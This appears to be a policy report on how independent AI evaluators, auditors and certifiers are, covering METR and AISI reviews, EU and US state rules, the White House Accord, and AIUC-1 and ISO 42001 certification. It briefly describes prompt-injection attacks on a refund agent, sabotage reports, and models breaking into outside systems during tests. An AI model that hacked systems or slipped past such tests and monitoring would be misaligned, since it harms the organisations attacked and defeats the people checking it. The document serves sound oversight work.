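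The difference affects how much readers have to trust the evaluator. A producer can publish the results, and others can often try something similar once the model is on sale. A reviewer may publish only a conclusion that rests on confidential evidence. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as a criticism, since it lets the public benefit from facts that a company won't release. Readers of such a conclusion can rely on little except the reviewer's skill and independence.

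Reviewers can reduce this problem by describing what they can't disclose. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 discusses the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. In its review of the February report on automated research, METR tried to mark every place where confidential evidence had influenced its conclusions, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

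The two jobs therefore call for somewhat different conditions. A reasonable division would be:

| Condition | Evaluator who produces evidence | Reviewer who reports a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The developer may choose, if others can repeat the tests | Someone other than the developer should choose, where possible |
| Payment | Disclosed, and never tied to results | Preferably from another source |
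| Scope | Freedom to choose methods and attacks | Freedom to ask for any record that bears on the claim |
| Access | The launch version, and one without safeguards | The unredacted report, raw records and staff who can answer questions |
| Publication | All results, including unfavourable ones | Disagreements, and a description of the confidential evidence |
| Staff interests | Disclosed | No shares for the lead reviewer, and a cooling-off period |

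METR both tests AI systems and reviews developers' reports. In its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, it used its own test results to support a conclusion that Anthropic's evidence could not. A reviewer with nothing but the developer's documents could only have called the case unproven. However, because METR relied on its own tests, its review carried a mild self-review threat. Using separate organisations for testing and review, as Buck prefers, would remove that threat, but there may not yet be enough skilled evaluators to do this every time.

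### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, combines both jobs in a single audit of a whole company. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
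| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer; some access to the systems' inner workings, internal records and staff in several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue, disclosed terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Payment from someone other than the company, stricter financial disclosure |
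| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could still have missed an ability that takes more skill to bring out, or a gap between the company's documents and its practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the first audits at this level. They acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call such work an audit.

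At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. This could expose a company that published only its favourable results, but not a hidden training run or a careful fraud. At AAL-3, the auditor would probably discover most concealment. A very sceptical outsider would still not rely on the result where the stakes were extremely high, and AAL-4 is meant for those cases. Brundage and colleagues have in mind, for example, an agreement between the United States and China in which each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

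The scheme's independence requirements get stricter as assurance rises, much as the EU's rules for banks do. But the light requirements at AAL-1 are questionable. An auditor with three weeks has to accept many of the company's statements without checking them, and a conflict of interest could easily affect which ones they question. Barring the lead auditor from owning shares at this level too would add little burden.

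Brundage and colleagues also propose a body like the PCAOB that would accredit evaluators, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They think a company's internal audit department is not independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. That is stricter than Swift's rule, but many more people outside an AI developer may have to rely on the result.

### What deep access costs

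Evaluators with the most access to an AI system have usually agreed to the strictest confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Even the developer's identity can be kept from their colleagues. This protects the developer, but leaves fewer people inside METR who can question the work before it is published.

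Developers have reason to ask for such precautions. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A similar attack on an evaluator that held an unreleased model could do serious harm.

Secrecy also affects what evaluators can publish. *Total research transparency would be nice* objects that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance everything they want to make public. An evaluator may lose some goodwill with the developer by arguing over each sentence, or publish a weaker report by giving way.

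Technology could reduce the conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments where evaluators can test a model without copying it and the developer can't watch the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, built on OpenMined's software, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Until such systems work for frontier models, an evaluator needs the developer's trust to get access.

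An evaluator's freedom depends on whether it could survive a developer refusing it access. Buck writes that Redwood Research depends little on official relationships with AI developers, so losing them would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten its existence. Redwood still took part in the test of OpenAI's monitoring, so an evaluator can sometimes have access without depending on it. A small firm whose income comes from pre-release tests is much more vulnerable to losing access.

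If a developer refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assume the worst, because otherwise companies could benefit from hiding problems. But this assumption can make an evaluator less credible. Buck describes how AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers, gave Google a low mark for security because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. An evaluator could avoid this by giving its best estimate of the risk and a separate mark for openness. The bank could then see when a developer was probably secure but had refused to prove it.

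### Government evaluators

A government institute such as AISI avoids several of these problems. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need the developer's fees and can keep testing even if its findings annoy the industry. AISI adds that state bodies can use national security information that private evaluators don't have. An evaluator who knows how real attackers operate can design a more realistic test of whether a model would help them.

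But public money doesn't guarantee access. AISI says it tests models before release with companies, and calls itself a constructive partner to them. OpenAI credits its partnerships with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, with improvements to its systems. Still, an institute that relies on companies' cooperation for access has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a private evaluator.

Governments also have interests of their own. A minister may want to attract AI companies to the country or buy their products for the armed forces, and might prefer not to publish an embarrassing report about a domestic firm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and they doubt that governments alone can supply enough expertise or move fast enough. Their proposed oversight body would therefore get its money from several sources, and several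 governments would help appoint its board.

Before 2025, AISI warned that the science was too immature for independent evaluations, including its own, to certify a system as safe.

Public funding can also create links between evaluators that look separate. AISI is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. These links are much less worrying than payments from a developer. Still, if METR and AISI both report that a model seems safe, the bank should check whether they ran different tests before counting their reports as two independent opinions.

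## What AI laws and commitments ask of testers and auditors

Whether an outsider must examine an AI developer's tests depends on where the developer does business and what it sells. The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI products and the models behind them, and a voluntary Code of Practice (2025) sets out in more detail what developers of the most capable models should do. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on large frontier developers. Six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment of 29 September 2026.

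| Instrument | Does it require adversarial testing? | May the developer do it alone? | Must an outsider test or review? | What makes the outsider independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | It requires testing, but doesn't name attacks as a method | Usually | Only for some systems | No part in designing, selling or using such systems, and no conflicting consultancy |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No, but the EU's AI Office may send experts | The experts must be independent of AI providers |
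| Code of Practice | Yes | Only under two exceptions | Yes, unless an exception applies | The conditions cover skill, security and confidentiality |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Not directly | Yes | No, but developers disclose how they use outsiders | No detailed test |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 | The auditor must be independent |
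| White House Accord | Not by name | Yes | Yes, a review of the developer's controls | The accord doesn't define it |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules for products apply to high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, sorts job applications or identifies people by their faces. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. The system must also withstand attempts to manipulate it, including inputs crafted to mislead it. The Act doesn't name adversarial testing as the way to show this, but a provider that never attacked its own system would have little evidence that the system meets the requirement.

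The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, it does this by "internal control", which involves no outsiders. Its own staff verify its quality management, examine the technical documentation and confirm that development followed the documented process. The procedure doesn't bar the people who built the system from checking it. A shop that uses its own employee to test its card system therefore faces a stricter independence rule than a company that certifies its own credit-scoring software.

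Some systems need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess conformity. The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (official EU technical standards) or the EU's substitute for them. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment for that kind of product, which often already involves a notified body.

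The notified body examines the provider's documents and can demand further evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The bank's auditor did something similar with the refund agent's red-team report, except that the law gives the notified body the power to insist.

The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and it may not do consultancy work that conflicts with its judgement. These rules deal well with the self-review threat, but the self-interest threat remains because the provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

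None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The regulation, dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

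Late standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If the standards still have gaps in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued a substitute, biometric providers will need a notified body to assess their systems, while providers of credit-scoring software will still be able to assess their own.

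The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because the list doesn't include answering payment queries or issuing refunds. The bank therefore can't expect a conformity assessment from the vendor, but DORA's graded testing rules do cover the agent as part of the bank's own systems.

### Models with systemic risk

The model underneath the refund agent falls under another part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

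Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This is the clearest legal duty in the table to attack an AI model, but developers don't have to use an outside tester. The annex on documentation calls for a description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a developer that uses only its own red team can comply.

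The developer must give that description on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under the Act, companies that build products on a model, like the refund agent's vendor, have a right to information about its capabilities and limitations, but not to the red-team records. The Act gives the vendor's own customers no right to either.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint experts independent of all AI providers to help. A developer that tests alone therefore has to consider that a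 better-placed tester may test the model later. This check is weaker than the random rechecks in Gujarat because a developer can't estimate how often the office will use this power.

### When a developer may skip the outside evaluator

The Code of Practice goes further than the Act: its safety and security chapter requires companies that have signed it to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

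A signatory can do without the outside evaluator in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the company has good grounds to consider acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and have no known difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship should rarely qualify, since developers release flagships because they score higher.

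The other exception applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, as the Code suggests. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company may go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This second exception is easier to abuse. The Code requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, but it can't make an evaluator accept unattractive terms. Few evaluators can test frontier models, and they may all be busy when several developers release models at once. A company that writes a poor call for evaluators could truthfully report that it found none. Still, abolishing the exception would either let a few evaluators delay every release or lead developers to hire unqualified ones.

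Under the Code, evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk and experience of model evaluations, suitable security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. These conditions do not limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from the developer, or require a cooling-off period for the developer's former employees. The Code does bar signatories from storing or analysing the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission.

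The company must explain its choices in a report to the AI Office. If it used outside evaluators, it must justify the selection and include any reports they have made available, subject to confidentiality. If it used none, it must explain which exception applied. A regulator can therefore challenge a weak justification, but the bank may see only a summary, because the Code calls for publishing only a summary, and only where necessary.

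The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A developer that refuses to sign must still do adversarial testing under Article 55 and can try to persuade the AI Office that its own staff's work is enough.

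### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people.

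The law requires the developer to describe its approach, including how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, but it doesn't require adversarial testing. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators can satisfy this clause by saying so. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

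SB 53 nevertheless makes a developer's own tests somewhat better evidence. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier model of a clean report, all three should raise the chance that a developer reports a flaw it has found. But a million dollars is very little to a company of this size, so the protection for employees may matter more, since any employee who saw a hidden result could report it.

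New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's SB 53 and also relies on published frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state is also setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's officials will know the financial sector's rules on independent testers, but the Act doesn't apply those rules to AI developers.

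Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. From then on, a developer's own account of its tests will not be enough to satisfy all three states.

An audit needs a stated requirement, and under a law modelled on published frameworks, the natural choice is the developer's own framework. A finding that a company did everything it promised is useful, but it is much like "no exceptions noted" in a SOC 2 report. If the framework promises a two-day red-team exercise, a two-day exercise is enough to pass. How much the Illinois audits reveal will therefore depend a great deal on what developers have written in their frameworks.

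### What developers' own frameworks promise

The evidence so far suggests that companies' promises are modest. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached 52%. The study graded what companies had written, so a firm with careful testers and a vague document would score badly. That is the right thing to grade for an audit against the framework, because an auditor can't hold a company to a practice it never committed to.

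The scores cover much more than outside review, so the wording of individual frameworks is more informative about it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to having third parties evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. It sets similar conditions for having third parties test its safeguards by attacking them. An auditor would rarely be able to find a breach of this commitment, because OpenAI decides whether the conditions have been met.

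Anthropic made a firmer promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to commissioning a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The policy expressly excluded substantive outcomes from that review, so the reviewer could have found that Anthropic completed every required test without judging whether the tests were any good.

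Developers often do more than they promise. In its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, METR has tested some models and read some confidential reports, though no law required it. Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks may discourage firm promises. A company that promises an outside test for every model risks a fine if it skips one, and it can avoid that risk by promising only to "consider" outside testing. Illinois's approach avoids part of this problem because the law itself requires an audit, whatever the developer's framework says.

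### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord at a White House meeting, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, holds the text. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it, including the four layers of controls and audits that each company committed to:

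- Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure the models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
- An internal checking team. A team with sufficient authority makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
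- An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- A board committee. An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This arrangement is a version of the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outside auditor added. But the checking team can both design the repair for a faulty monitoring system and later report that the monitoring works. Banks try to keep these two jobs apart, because a team that does both is reviewing its own work. The company could avoid this by having the team demand repairs and leaving the engineers to make them.

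*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* identifies four decisions that determine how much assurance such a team can give: what it examines, whether its members are employees or contractors, how often it works, and what sensitive information it can see. The accord leaves all four to the company. A company could, for instance, hire the same firm for its internal checks and its external audit, which would reduce two layers of checking to one.

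As with a SOC 2 report, a favourable conclusion from the external layer would be about the company's controls and would not necessarily mean that the models resist attack. "Auditor or evaluator" covers both a firm that reads test records and one that attacks the model, and the company can choose either. If it chooses the first, it would meet its commitment without any outsider trying to make the model misbehave.

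Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories accept in the text that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Some of them played down how much the accord settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start.

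The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out. (The list names SpaceX, which owns xAI.)

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own that watches over the safety of its models |
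| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would check. This could help if the auditors say early on which standards are too vague to audit. But an auditor who helps write the standards and then judges compliance with them faces a self-review threat, so auditors would do better to comment on drafts and leave the writing to the companies.

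The hiring deadline is also tight. There are about 19 working days between the agreement and the end of the year, slightly fewer than the Code of Practice suggests for a public call alone. A company that began its search in September should meet the deadline, but one that didn't will be tempted to hire a firm it already uses. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so all six could meet the December deadline just by signing contracts.

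### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord has drawn criticism from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and customers would have trouble telling the assessments apart. Desai's examples are an evaluator that reviews controls it helped design, and one that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

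The article discloses that Avani Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, likewise calls for rules for auditors, which would benefit firms including A-LIGN. It argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who face competitors that undercut them.

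The people making this argument have a clear commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them. Anyone can check that the accord lacks the definition, and the dispute over fast SOC 2 reports suggests how cheap auditors might win business from careful ones. The commercial interest matters more in judging the proposed remedy. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, open methods and independent reviews of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Accreditation would benefit firms that already have it and could exclude a small research group that is much better at attacking models. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically have the skills to assess every part of an AI system.

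There is also a serious case for leaving the definitions open. There are so few evaluators of frontier models that a strict rule on fees or former employees might disqualify most of them before the first audit. Testing methods also change quickly. The EU passed a law that depended on detailed standards that didn't exist yet, and when the standards came late, legislators postponed the duties. The accord's signatories can start at once, and they have agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, which could come to include rules for auditors. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes this path to self-regulation as in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open. Even Desai warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers.

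These reasons are much stronger for test methods than for conflicts of interest. The best way to attack a model may change in six months, but letting a firm audit controls it designed will still be a bad idea. Accountants wrote rules against such conflicts long before frontier models existed. The signatories could adopt three of them without waiting for any technical standard: the auditor must not have designed or run the controls, the auditor must disclose all payments and shareholdings, and the company must not rewrite the auditor's conclusion. None of these would exclude a skilled evaluator merely for being small or new.

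It's less obvious who should write such rules. If the companies write them at their regular meetings, they will be deciding who may audit them. The December deadlines don't settle this, because the minimum standards due in January cover the companies' technical controls, not the people hired to check them. Unless the companies go further on their own, a customer who hears in January that a developer has "hired an independent external auditor" will have to ask who the auditor is, what else the developer pays it for and what it may publish.

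## What customers accept

The law gives a bank little right to see how a vendor tested its product, but the bank can refuse to buy the refund agent until it has seen more. What vendors disclose therefore depends largely on what customers ask for. Business buyers usually ask for some of these documents:

| Document | Who produces it | What it shows about adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The vendor answers the buyer's questions | Only what the buyer thought to ask |
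| Penetration-test summary | The vendor or its testing firm shortens the full report | That someone attacked a stated system, often with few details of what they found |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant examines the vendor's controls | Whether the vendor ran the tests it promised, if it promised any |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body examines how the vendor manages AI | Little about whether a particular agent resists attack |
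| AI agent certificate, such as AIUC-1 | A certifier and an audit firm examine one agent | That testers attacked the agent and the certifier accepted the results |

A questionnaire costs little and can be informative if the buyer asks for specifics. A vendor can truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you red-team your AI?" after an afternoon's work, but will find it harder to give an uninformative answer when asked how many attacks it tried on the current version and how many succeeded.

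A penetration-test summary may not cover the AI at all. The refund agent runs on a website with user accounts and servers, and a conventional tester can attack all of these without trying to persuade the agent to give a refund. The summary would be accurate, but it wouldn't address the bank's main worry.

The AICPA may soon change the SOC 2 criteria, under which a penetration test is still optional. It is taking comments on a draft update until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the changes to cover newer technologies such as AI.

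Sensiba, an American accounting firm, argues in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports focus on IT controls and can't establish whether a customer should trust an AI system. It sells an alternative, the agreed-upon procedures report, in which an accountant carries out steps the parties chose beforehand and reports the results without an overall opinion. For example, a bank could have an accountant count the test conversations on the vendor's server and compare the count with the total given in the red-team report.

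### Evidence about buyers, and sellers' claims

It is hard to know how much weight buyers give to these documents, because many public statements about demand come from people who sell them. In *What is AIUC-1*, Joe Sigman (2026) writes that large companies increasingly include AI governance in their vendor evaluations. Sigman works for Schellman, which audits companies against AIUC-1. Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI* quotes CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, on "growing demand from major players" for AI assurance, which accountants hope to provide. Both claims may well be right, but a buyer who asks about AI governance may still want to test the product, so neither shows that buyers accept a certificate instead.

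Vendors' spending is slightly better evidence of what customers accept. BlackLine, which sells software to companies' finance departments, announced in November 2026 that it was the first business of its kind to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A vendor is unlikely to go through certification unless it expects some benefit, but that benefit need not come from customers' demands. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises vendors that getting certified early can let them shape discussions about security even if no buyer has asked for certification.

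If the allegations against the software company Delve are true, some buyers accept SOC 2 reports without reading them closely, since Delve's former customers raised the alarm rather than the companies that received the reports.

The strongest evidence comes from written rules for regulated buyers. Under DORA, the card industry's standard and the American guidance on bank models, a vendor's certificate cannot replace the buyer's own checks.

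### How a vendor earns an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that announced $15 million of initial funding in July 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). It has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

Sigman describes a process that takes most companies four to eight weeks. With details from other participants, it runs as follows:

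1. Scope: the vendor and its assessors settle which agent to examine. Vendors with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
2. Gap assessment: AIUC's staff gather the vendor's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, and identify what is missing.
3. Fixes: AIUC's staff work with the vendor to close the gaps, which may involve new policies, working practices or technical changes.
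4. Adversarial testing: AIUC attacks the agent. Its tests include prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that the agent reads) and attempts to make the agent leak data or misuse its tools.
5. Audit: an accredited firm, chosen by the vendor, examines the evidence and writes a report. Sensiba, one of these firms, says the auditor has to review the agent's code, configuration and logs.
6. Certificate: AIUC issues it. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor, it lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it valid.

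AIUC also accredits the auditors. Schellman became the first in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba (2026) lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other accredited auditors. Sensiba itself received full accreditation on 4 November, after a witness audit, in which an accreditor typically watches a firm carry out a real audit.

The scheme has two strengths as a source of evidence. Schellman says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, far more than a SOC 2 report requires. A vendor also can't hire several testing firms and show customers the most favourable report, because AIUC runs the technical tests for everyone.

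Quarterly testing suits a product that changes often, but it can still leave a gap. If the vendor moves the refund agent to a new model the day after a test, customers could use the new version for three months before AIUC tests it.

### How independent AIUC is

Fieldguide (2026), a certified vendor whose agents help accounting firms, describes AIUC-1 as "independent verification". BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers buyers "credible, independent evidence". AIUC is a separate company from the vendors it certifies, but some of the threats to independence listed in the accountants' code still apply.

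The self-review threat is the clearest. Suppose AIUC advises the vendor to make the refund agent ignore any customer who claims a manager has approved a payment. AIUC then tests the agent with messages that make this claim, and the agent refuses them all. The testers may not think to put the claim in a photo of a receipt, because they had typed messages in mind when they proposed the fix. Neither Sigman nor Schellman says whether different people at AIUC give the advice and run the attacks. Using separate staff would reduce the threat, but AIUC would still be judging its own advice.

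The card industry's guidance and the EU's rules for notified bodies are stricter about independence, and AIUC would have trouble meeting either if it also helped with the safeguards being tested.

The outside auditor is a partial remedy, because someone other than AIUC examines the evidence. But the auditor relies on AIUC for accreditation, so an audit firm that thought AIUC's tests were weak would have to criticise the company that decides whether it can keep selling AIUC-1 audits. This creates both a self-interest threat and an intimidation threat, even if AIUC never pressures anyone.

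Auditors may also take part in the preparations. Schellman offers "certification guidance", and Sensiba says that companies work with an accredited auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. Auditors ordinarily point out missing policies during an audit, but writing one would create a self-review threat for the auditor too.

Schellman's own chief executive, Desai, objected to evaluators reviewing controls they helped to design. That objection applies to AIUC as much as to the auditors whom AI developers hire under the White House Accord.

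### Zeltser's criticisms and AIUC's answer

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, accepts that an AIUC-1 report is useful evidence that somebody tested an agent's safeguards, but he is concerned about the scope of the testing. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can decide what counts as one and which tools and data to include. He is also concerned that vendors choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business and may therefore examine the evidence less closely.

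Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the AI agent insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC's roles to the credit rating system, in which companies pay the agencies that rate them. Those payments contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

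AIUC's founders answer that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a better answer than a promise to be objective. Rating agencies had no comparable financial stake in the bonds they rated.

How well insurance discourages AIUC from certifying flawed agents depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIUC would earn $50,000 by certifying and insuring an agent it suspects has a flaw, and that the flaw has a 20% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected claim is $200,000, so AIUC would expect to lose money on the certificate if it had to pay the whole claim. If other insurers carried nine-tenths of the risk, AIUC's expected share would be only $20,000, and it would still expect to profit.

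The incentive also disappears if a vendor gets the certificate but doesn't buy the insurance. An insurer that discovers a weakness can raise the premium or exclude losses it causes from the policy, without refusing the certificate. A bank that wants to rely on this argument should ask whether the vendor is insured through AIUC, how much of the risk AIUC keeps, and whether the policy covers the bank's own losses.

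Sensiba reports that more than 250 security leaders belong to the consortium behind AIUC-1, up from about 60 in Schellman's February announcement. They work for likely buyers, so their membership is some evidence of interest, but it doesn't commit their employers to accepting the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, added AIUC-1 to its public registry in June (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). It had helped develop the standard, so its endorsement isn't an outside check.

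AIUC could deal with much of the criticism without giving up its tests. For example, it could leave the fixes to other firms and let the auditor choose a sample of attacks for a second tester to repeat.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification compares

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and ways of handling risk. Its certifiers are more clearly separated from the companies they examine than AIUC is. Bodies such as ANAB, an American organisation, accredit the certifiers. ANAB did not write the standard or certify the vendors. It granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba.

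Certifiers also have to stay out of their clients' preparations, so that the same organisation doesn't build a management system and then certify it. DNV tells clients in *The 8 steps to certification* that, as a third-party certification body, it "cannot help you implement your management system". DNV does sell them training and digital tools, so the separation isn't total, and the company being examined still pays the fees.

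ISO/IEC 42001 is weak evidence for the bank's purposes because of what the certifiers examine. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that in these yearly audits, auditors review documents and meet the people responsible for the controls. They can confirm that the vendor has a sensible procedure for testing its agents without knowing whether a customer could trick the refund agent.

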